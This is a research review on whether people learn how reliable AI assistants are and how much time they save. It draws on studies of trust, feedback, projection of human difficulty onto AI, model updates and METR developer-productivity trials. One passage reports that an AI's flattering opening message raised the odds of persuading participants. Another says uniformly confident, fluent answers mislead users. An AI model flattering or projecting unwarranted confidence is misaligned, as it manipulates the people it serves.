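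The second row of the table also describes the students in the earlier experiments. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The adviser agreed with two of the answers and disagreed with two, however accurate it was, so students couldn't use agreement to tell a good adviser from a bad one. This isolated the effect of feedback, but it removed a cue that works well for people who are usually right when they feel sure. The results without feedback may therefore understate what an expert could learn in her own field.

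*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) provides some evidence of this. Its 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly named either shapes or animals. Half the items were familiar, such as triangles or cats, and half were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the kakapo. Participants received no feedback, but they rarely needed it for familiar items. With ordinary shapes, they judged the AI's answers correctly 99.7% of the time. The odds that they would accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when it had just named a familiar item correctly as when it had just named one incorrectly.

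Unlike the students, these participants trusted the AI less after seeing its errors. One likely reason is that calling a rectangle a circle is obviously wrong, whereas a fluent adviser can make a wrong answer about physics sound plausible. What participants were told also affected their trust. After ten trials at 20% accuracy, the AI returned to 80%. Just before this improvement, some participants read a message saying that the AI's model had been updated. Pareek and colleagues found that these participants ended up trusting the AI more than they had before its errors, while those who saw the same improvement without the message recovered only part of their trust.

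A single accuracy figure may be enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate over the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. The bookkeeper has no such figure for her tax questions.

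### Fluency and confidence

People who can't judge whether an answer is correct can still judge it by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly, and many of the questions were too specialised for most participants to check. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

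Steyvers and colleagues then compared explanations with different wording. When the explanations sounded unsure on questions where the model gave its answer a low probability, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is therefore a useful cue only if it varies with accuracy, and an assistant that sounds equally sure of everything can mislead people. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now. Today's models would get far more of these questions right, so people should overestimate them less, but a long explanation of a wrong answer may be just as convincing.

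Flattery may work in a similar way. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high if the AI's first message flattered the participant. They controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation but did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

Trusting a chatbot is not the same as being able to tell when it is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in a chatbot did better on questions it answered correctly and worse on questions it answered incorrectly. People who knew more about chatbots did better when it was wrong. Researchers also can't rely on people's own accounts of whether they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that some people who claimed to verify everything a language model wrote had also accepted its summaries uncritically.

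### Trust over days and weeks

Most of these experiments lasted under an hour, and there is much less evidence on longer use. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, found that use of language models was the strongest predictor of trust in the information they provide. Using them might increase trust, but people who already trust them might also use them more. To separate the two, researchers need to follow the same people over time.

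*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found that they rated AI as clearly more reliable over time. The paper interprets the changes in their attitudes as calibration. But the higher ratings are better calibrated only if the AI was reliable enough to justify them, and familiarity alone might also have raised the ratings.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tracked daily ratings from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants rated the chatbots more highly as the days went by, whether or not the chatbots used personal information. Perceived competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, or just over half a point between the first day and the last. Participants also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, although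 they didn't find its responses any more appropriate.

These participants' opinion of the chatbot's competence rose even though nobody told them whether its advice was right, which would be hard to do for relationship advice. Some of them may have tried the advice and found that it worked, or learned to ask better questions. Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the advice, so their experiment can't show whether the higher ratings were deserved. The rise doesn't contradict the flat results of the student experiment without feedback, because that experiment tracked how often students switched answers, not how competent they thought the adviser was.

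Late feedback can instead lower people's trust in an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used their usual chatbots for two weeks with a browser extension installed. The extension prompted them to rate an answer right after the conversation and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 71 conversations rated twice, the trust rating changed for 40, and it fell for 32 of those.

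The fall was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it comes from eight people who rated several qualities of each answer. High first ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. The interviews are more informative about how people get feedback. One participant confidently described a workplace policy to colleagues based on a ChatGPT answer, until one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and found the meal disappointing. Both discovered the problem because they had used the answer in a situation that could reveal it.

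Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked about individual answers, and people who rate one answer lower may still rely just as much on the next. In daily check-ins over the same two weeks, participants kept agreeing with their chatbots and acting on their advice.

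## Do lessons from one task or model hold for the next?

The bookkeeper sees the assistant answer only some of the questions she might ask, and she guesses how it would answer the rest. Even if she finds out which of the answers she saw were right, the lesson may not apply to a different task or to the version of the assistant she uses next month.

With people, she has a good way of guessing. If a trainee gets an easy question wrong, he will probably struggle with hard ones, and if he gets a hard one right, she hardly needs to check his arithmetic. Suppose that half of trainees are strong and half are weak. Strong trainees get 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and weak trainees get 80% and 30%. Suppose also that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, but that its errors have nothing to do with what people find difficult. A strong AI gets 80% of all questions right,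 and a weak one gets 30%. Bayes' rule then gives these chances of a right answer to the next question:

| What she has seen | Trainee, next easy question | Trainee, next hard question | AI, next question of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 89% | 55% | 55% |
| Wrong on an easy question | 82% | 35% | 41% |
| Wrong on a hard question | 84% | 41% | 41% |
| Right on an easy question | 90% | 58% | 66% |
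| Right on a hard question | 93% | 66% | 66% |

A trainee damages his reputation more by getting an easy question wrong than a hard one, but both errors should count equally against the AI. The most dangerous mistake is in the last row. After answering a hard question correctly, the trainee has a 93% chance of getting an easy one right, while the AI has only a 66% chance. If the bookkeeper judges the AI as she would a trainee, she will stop checking its answers to easy questions just after it gets a hard one right.

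### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

People do seem to judge AI in roughly this way, according to Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*. They call the tendency "Human Projection" and describe it in two parts. First, the user thinks of the AI as having a single level of ability, so that an AI that is better at one task should be better at the others too. Hard successes and easy failures then reveal the most about its ability. Models for scoring school tests make similar assumptions about students. Second, the user judges how difficult a task is for the AI partly by how difficult it is for people:

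perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

A user with a λ of 0 judges correctly how hard tasks are for the AI, while a user with a λ of 1 assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that users rely on what they know about people because they have only a vague idea of what is hard for an AI.

To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got 82% of the problems right, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had.

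When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, participants' estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by about three points, and their estimates for a person fell by more than six. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate, but their estimates were too high at one end of the difficulty range and too low at the other. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

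Dreyfuss and Raux also had participants estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving a very hard problem, see it succeed or fail on a different problem, and then estimate the chance again. Successes on harder problems raised the estimate more, by 1.6 points for each ten points of difficulty. Failures on harder problems lowered it less, by 0.8 points for each ten.

The effect for failures is smaller than the effect for successes, but it is probably better evidence of projection. Participants always had to predict the result on a hard problem. If they had only expected similar problems to have similar results, without thinking about ability, they would have reacted more to successes on hard problems than on easy ones. But they would also have reacted more to failures on hard problems, and they reacted more to failures on easy ones.

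Other experiments also found that people treat AI much as they treat each other. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people projected their own choices onto AI about as strongly as onto other people, but they predicted other people's choices much more accurately. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This expectation might explain why beliefs carried over slightly between unrelated tasks in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

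### Does it affect what people do?

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey answers a question by choosing the closest match from a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it has usually given a good answer to a different question. The 905 participants, mostly current or expecting parents, each read three useful answers and then two useless ones, all from real conversations.

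One group saw the chatbot Dewey misunderstand questions as a person might, and the other saw stranger misunderstandings. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat in the first group, or recommend a brand of baby food in the second. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but the stranger ones lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike ones did. After seeing the stranger answers, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group.

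In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw the stranger mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Those percentages represent about six and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on stated beliefs. Someone who knows nothing about how a chatbot works may have no better guide than how a person would behave, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that participants were irrational.

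In an interview for MIT IDE, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that developers might train AI with extra weight on avoiding the mistakes that damage trust most. This could keep people from abandoning a good AI over an odd mistake, but it could also keep them using a bad one.

A more recent experiment found little effect on reliance. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

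Participants' bids to pay for AI averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids were lower when the errors had been on simple diagrams (23 cents against 25), but the difference was not significant. Participants' ratings of how much AI helps them did fall significantly more after errors on simple diagrams.

Anthis and colleagues think the pattern of errors may have been too easy to spot. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, and people who can see exactly where a tool fails have less need to guess from its general ability. Participants also saw ten results, while those in the mathematics experiment saw one before updating.

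The bids may also not have been a sensitive enough measure. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate it showed in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids differed by only six cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. If people reacted this weakly to the number of errors, the experiment had little chance of detecting a reaction to where the errors occurred.

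### Why experience may not correct the mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux use a formal model to show why a user who judges AI by human standards might keep doing so despite experience. In the model, the user gives an easy task and a hard task to either people or an AI, and she sees the AI's results only on the tasks she gives it. Her choice is stable if the belief that best explains those results also makes that choice look best. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

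Suppose λ is 1, so the user fully projects human difficulty onto the AI. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because she sees no results that could contradict her low opinion of it. Using it for only one of the two tasks is never stable. If it does better than people on that task, she concludes that it is more able than people and gives it the other task too. If it does worse, she stops using it. Using it for both tasks is stable if its results look good enough overall, even if people would do one task better.

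Under-adoption and over-adoption can therefore both last indefinitely. Getting stuck never using AI doesn't really depend on projection, since anyone who gives up on an AI stops collecting evidence about it. Lasting over-adoption does depend on it, because the user keeps seeing the AI's poor results on one task but attributes them to the task's difficulty or to the AI's overall ability being slightly lower.

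Dreyfuss and Raux tested the prediction about over-adoption by having participants decide 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI. Participants saw whether each choice had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level, where people got 78% right and the AI got 66%. The other half were at high-school level, where people got 23% right and the AI still got 66%. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

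Fifty-nine participants used an AI presented as human-like and named "Morgan", while the other 58 used the same AI described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Making the AI seem less human apparently helped people notice that its strengths differed from theirs.

Most people in both groups therefore settled on the split that a full projector could never sustain, so the formal model describes a minority at best. Some of that minority may have been unlucky, since a participant who gave 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time by chance. The mistake also made little difference to the score. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

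The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, there was also less over-adoption with the black box, but people didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for people because the instructions hadn't mentioned school levels.

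### Has the mismatch shrunk?

Researchers first measured these inferences on a large scale when GPT-4 was the strongest model. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

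For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when it would, and estimated that people would change their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect expectations about chemistry, but a wrong one was more likely to. This fits the idea that people take failures on easy questions especially seriously.

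Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can serve its users worse if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do well and gives it all three. The second user gets a larger share of wrong answers, even though the second model can do more.

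They then compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best if a user relied on a model whenever she thought it was more than 50% likely to be right, but worst if she required 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from zero to one. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, and having fewer wrong answers barely raises it. GPT-4's last place means that its errors were very slightly harder to foresee, but a user could still have encountered fewer errors with GPT-4 than with any of the other models.

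Today's models make far fewer errors on questions like these and would presumably solve nearly all the school problems that GPT-3.5 attempted, so a user who still expected 65% accuracy on the hardest ones would be much too pessimistic. But what is hard for models still differs from what is hard for people. On the architecture questions in *ARCH-B* (2026), people were better at matching a floor plan to a view of the building's exterior than at the reverse (37% against 32%). For the 25 models, which included Claude Fable 5, the reverse was easier on average (58% against 50%). People's scores were not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the order of difficulty is less certain for people than for the models.

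*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in French trivia. Models' overall accuracy fell from 60% on questions labelled beginner to 48% on those labelled expert. But on their weakest topics, models did little better than guessing even on beginner questions, whereas five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model correctly defines a concept such as metaphor but fails to recognise examples of it.

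These three works compare models with people or with human understanding, but none measures what users expect. The mismatch in difficulty has clearly persisted into 2026 on at least some tasks, though the number of errors has fallen. Whether users now predict those errors any better is an open question. Answering it would take a survey like the one by Vafa and colleagues, with current models and people who have had a few more years to get used to them.

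### When the assistant changes

An update that improves the assistant could make the bookkeeper's work worse, even if she had learned exactly which tasks the old version was good at. Suppose the old version gets 80 of her 100 questions right and all its errors are about payroll. She knows this, so she checks the payroll answers, corrects the errors and ends up with 100 right answers. The new version gets 90 right, but six of its ten errors are about sales tax, which she has learned not to check. If she still catches the other four, she ends up with 94 right answers.

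In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in systems that advise people on high-stakes decisions. They call an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three domains, and proposed penalising new errors during training, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for more compatibility. Their work predates today's assistants, which handle far more kinds of task, so an update could disrupt far more of the bookkeeper's habits.

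After an update, users must also decide how much to count old evidence. Say the bookkeeper has seen the old version get 55 of 100 tax answers right. The new version is right 85% of the time, and she sees it get 17 of the next 20 right. If she counts the old answers in full, the Bayesian formula gives an estimate of only 60% for the new version's accuracy. The estimate rises to 75% if she counts the 100 old answers as ten, and to 85% if she discards them.

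Discarding them seems best here, but only because the assistant has improved. If the new version were still right 55% of the time, an estimate based on 20 answers would typically be off by 11 points, and one based on all 120 by less than five. She can't tell in advance whether the new version is better. An announcement may help her decide. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people who read that a model had been updated regained more trust when it improved. But an announcement rarely shows whether the update has made any difference to questions like hers. If it mentions success in advanced mathematics, she may well expect too much of the assistant's simple arithmetic.

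The same trade-off arises if the assistant improves gradually. Suppose that after every answer she closes a fixed fraction a of the gap between her belief and the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If the assistant's accuracy rises by g points per answer, her belief ends up trailing it by an average of

g / a

At that distance, she learns just enough from each answer to keep up with the improvement. Halving her learning rate doubles the lag. But a lower rate also makes her belief steadier, because a lucky or unlucky answer moves it less. The table shows the typical total error, in percentage points, for an assistant whose accuracy is around 70%. With three questions a week, the slower improvement amounts to about 16 points a year and the faster one to about 31.

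| Share of the gap closed per answer | Error from chance alone | Total error if accuracy rises 0.1 points per answer | Total error if it rises 0.2 points per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| 2.5% | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The slower learner estimates the assistant's accuracy better than the faster learner when the assistant improves slowly, and worse when it improves quickly. Updating slowly is therefore not always a mistake, but it causes larger errors as progress speeds up. The user who weighs every answer equally was ideal when accuracy never changed, but now does worst in the long run. If accuracy rises steadily from 55% to 85%, the average of everything she has seen is only 70%.

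Users rely too little on an assistant that has improved if their beliefs about it haven't caught up. Projection, or judging AI by human standards, can prolong this. In an extension of Dreyfuss and Raux's model, users who project adopt AI later than they should, and once it seems good enough they adopt it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

Users who have already given up are the slowest to notice an improvement, because they no longer see any answers. If the bookkeeper stopped asking about tax after a bad month, she won't notice that a new version is better, no matter how quickly she learns from the answers she sees. But she could test each new version on 20 old tax questions whose answers she has since confirmed. That would usually be enough to tell an assistant that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 55% of the time, and she wouldn't have to wait for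 an error in a client's return.

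## Does using AI teach people how much it saves them?

The bookkeeper may eventually learn the right answer to a tax question, but it is harder for her to find out how much time the assistant saves her. Suppose she writes an email with its help in eight minutes. To work out the saving, she would need to know how long the email would have taken without the assistant. Writing the same email again unaided wouldn't tell her, because she now knows what to say.

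She could compare her usual times with and without the assistant, but she chooses which emails to give it. It will look slower than it is if she gives it the awkward ones, which take longer however she writes them, and faster if she gives it the routine ones.

She could solve this problem by tossing a coin before each email, using the assistant on heads, writing by hand on tails, and recording how long each one takes. Suppose her emails take ten minutes by hand on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. If the assistant saves five minutes per email, she needs about 16 emails of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it saves one minute, she needs about 400 of each kind. Without a test like this, she has to rely on her impression of how long the work would have taken.

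### Predicted and measured savings on simple tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* describes three experiments, with a total of 2,691 American adults, that tested how accurate such impressions are. The researchers wrote an easy and a difficult version of 12 kinds of task. For example, one task was to add two numbers in the easy version and seven in the difficult one. Even the difficult versions take less than five minutes by hand. Participants who used AI typed into a chat box on the same page, connected to GPT-4o, an older model.

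In Study 1, 498 people each did four tasks and could use the AI whenever they liked. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group read the same tasks, said how they would prefer to do them, and chose AI for 33%. On easy tasks the figures were 38% and 20%, and on difficult tasks they were 57% and 46%.

The researchers treat the 33% as a prediction, but it may partly reflect preference. A person may prefer to do a sum in her head and still use a chatbot that is already on the screen. One participant in Study 3 said, "I used AI because it was there." Comparing separate groups also can't show that any particular person misjudged herself, though such mistakes would not be surprising, since people also misreport how they use AI for personal questions.

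In Study 2, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without the AI. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or to use the AI at least once per task. A hidden timer recorded how long they took.

| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

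Let H be the average time a task takes by hand and A the average time it takes with AI, and let H\* and A\* be the average predictions. The researchers say there is a "speedup illusion" when

H\* − A\* > H − A

People predicted H well, so nearly all of the error came from A, which was twice as long as they expected. They predicted that help from another, highly intelligent participant would save them far less time than AI would, only about 11 seconds.

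The measured saving of 7.5 seconds wasn't quite statistically significant, and it averages tasks that AI sped up with tasks it slowed down. On easy tasks, people took 60.2 seconds by hand and 70.2 seconds with AI. If easy and difficult tasks count equally in the overall averages, AI saved about 25 seconds on the difficult ones. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added 35 seconds to naming the colour you get by mixing white and black.

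### Where the time went

The researchers split the time with AI into three parts:

A = P + M + R

Writing prompts (P) took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task. Reading and using the reply (R) took another 37.6 seconds. The model took only 2.9 seconds to reply (M) in a companion study by the same team, with 1,237 people and similar tasks (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*).

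A faster model would therefore have made little difference to these results. Making it easier to give the AI a task might help more, since people who pasted in the instructions as their prompt finished in 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own. Clearer replies would sometimes help too. On a logic puzzle in the companion study, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it. They spent much of that time reading GPT-4o's long answers, which one participant called "a bit abstruse".

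AI did make the tasks feel easier. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, people in Study 2 rated tasks 2.36 when done by hand and 1.74 with AI. They had predicted 2.66 and 1.76, so the saving was about a third smaller than they expected. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. That would explain the results, but neither study tested it directly.

Using AI for a simple task therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. The bookkeeper might happily spend an extra ten seconds to avoid some thinking. It is a mistake if she uses the assistant because she thinks it is quicker, and many participants in Study 3 gave speed as their reason. The time comparison also leaves out quality, because the researchers first dropped wrong and careless answers, which made up 4.7% of answers by hand and 2.3% with AI.

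Ordinary experience doesn't seem to have corrected the error. In the companion study, how often people used AI did not predict how badly they misjudged its speed. This is only a correlation, and frequent users may be faster at prompting, so they may have been right to expect larger savings. But if everyday use taught people what AI saves them, frequent users' estimates should have been noticeably more accurate.

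### After two tasks with AI

To test the effect of experience, Study 3 randomly assigned 592 participants to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks by hand, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

Participants who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. Starting by hand didn't reduce later use below that of the questionnaire group, so the gap arose because starting with AI increased later use. The tasks were, on average, faster to do by hand. When asked at the end whether this was so, most participants leaned towards agreeing, but those who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

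AI tended to slow participants down on easy tasks and save them time on difficult ones. If they were learning from the time tasks took, those who had first used AI on easy tasks should have been less keen to use it again than those who had first used it on difficult ones. Instead, they used it at least as much afterwards. But participants had no clock to look at and did each task in only one way, so they couldn't compare times with and without AI.

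The researchers acknowledge that the extra use may have been inertia. Some participants said they carried on with the chatbot because they were already using it. Participants also gave their views on speed after the last two tasks, so some may have been justifying the choice they had just made. Two rounds of practice could also have made them a little faster with the chatbot, which would make their higher opinion of it partly correct. Study 3 is good evidence that a few minutes of use doesn't correct people's beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes those beliefs less accurate. It can't show what happens over months.

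### A longer test with programmers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran something like the bookkeeper's coin test on real work in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

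| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The developers' forecast of how AI would affect their task times was 43 percentage points from the truth, and their estimate after the experiment was only four points closer. They did predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

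Unlike most users, these developers could fairly compare working with and without AI. Each had done some tasks each way, and the measured slowdown was calculated from times they had reported themselves. But each did only about 15 tasks, too few for one developer to tell reliably whether AI had helped. If task times have a standard deviation of half their average, the difference between two averages of seven or eight tasks would typically be off by about 26% of the average time. About one in four developers whom AI slowed by 19% would then seem to have been sped up by it.

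Bad luck like this can explain why an individual developer didn't notice the slowdown, but not why the average estimate was so favourable, because chance errors would mostly cancel out across 16 people. Either the developers never compared their times, or their expectations were strong enough to outweigh what they saw. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, which may also have contributed to the favourable estimates.

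Becker and colleagues also found no clear sign that developers got faster with Cursor over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The slowdown finding is now dated. It involved models that newer ones have long overtaken, and developers who knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. It was also uncertain at the time, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, allowed for the kind of variation between trials that is common in medicine and economics, and put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger. Even if AI had slowed them down by only 2%, their estimate afterwards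 would have been 22 points too optimistic.

### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. By February 2026 it had decided to change the method. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons and the results. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

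METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

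One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The 18 hours saved are therefore missing from the experiment's results. But the 20 hours is an estimate, and developers in the first trial got this kind of estimate wrong.

Leaving out these tasks lowers the measured saving only if developers can tell in advance where AI will help most, and there is some evidence that they can. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have a fair idea of which tasks suit AI while still misjudging how much time it saves them.

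By refusing, these developers showed that they valued AI more than what METR was offering. The refusals don't show that AI saved time, because the developers could also have valued it for making work easier. Refusing also makes it harder for them to learn whether AI saves them time, because people who do everything with AI never see how long the work takes without it. Their memory of working by hand gets older, and their skills may change as well.

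### What people say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Those answers can all be honest. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes the gain on the tasks a person used to do, the gain on the tasks she does now, and the gain in value. Suppose the bookkeeper used to spend 20 hours a week on emails and 20 on tax returns. AI halves the time for emails, so her old work now takes 30 hours. She has no more clients to take on, so she spends the other ten hours making 20 charts of clients' spending, each of which would have taken three hours by hand.

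| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is her old work? | 40 hours by hand ÷ 30 hours with AI | 1.3 times |
| How long would this week's work have taken by hand? | 100 hours by hand ÷ 40 hours with AI | 2.5 times |
| How much more is her work worth, if the charts add a tenth to its value? | 110% ÷ 100% | 1.1 times |

She would never have made the charts by hand, and her clients hardly value them, but if she thinks of the 60 hours they would have taken, she will feel that AI has transformed her work. Measuring output can exaggerate the gain for similar reasons. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from this only that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

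Using AI may also create work for other people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied the records of 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that the firms' output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revising. A programmer who finishes early may not notice the extra time a colleague spends checking the code.

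The survey can't show how accurate the answers were, and it probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public results it could see, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suggests that they may have lowered their estimates because they knew developers had overestimated their savings in 2025, which could have made their estimates more accurate or too low. It also suggests that they may do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing the earlier findings made its staff more accurate.

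That is possible, but the survey gives little reason to prefer it. A lower estimate is more accurate only if the higher ones were too high, and nobody measured how much AI was actually saving these people. The 2025 result also came from much weaker models, so anyone who still had it in mind in 2026 could easily have underestimated the savings. And METR's staff may have been reluctant to give high estimates to their employer, which was well known for showing that people overestimate their savings. Researchers could test whether knowing about the 2025 result helps by describing it to a random half of a group of workers, then comparing everyone's estimates with measured savings.

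### Two separate claims

How much time AI saves depends on the task and the date, so these results don't show that it saves little time in general. METR's most recent experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), shows how quickly the savings change. In this pilot from the end of November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

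Setting one task for everyone prevents people from holding back the tasks they least want to do by hand. But both groups had AI, so the pilot measures the difference between two models, not the saving from using AI at all. A broader result from early November doesn't measure that saving either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at roughly twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Neither result shows whether users know how much AI saves them.

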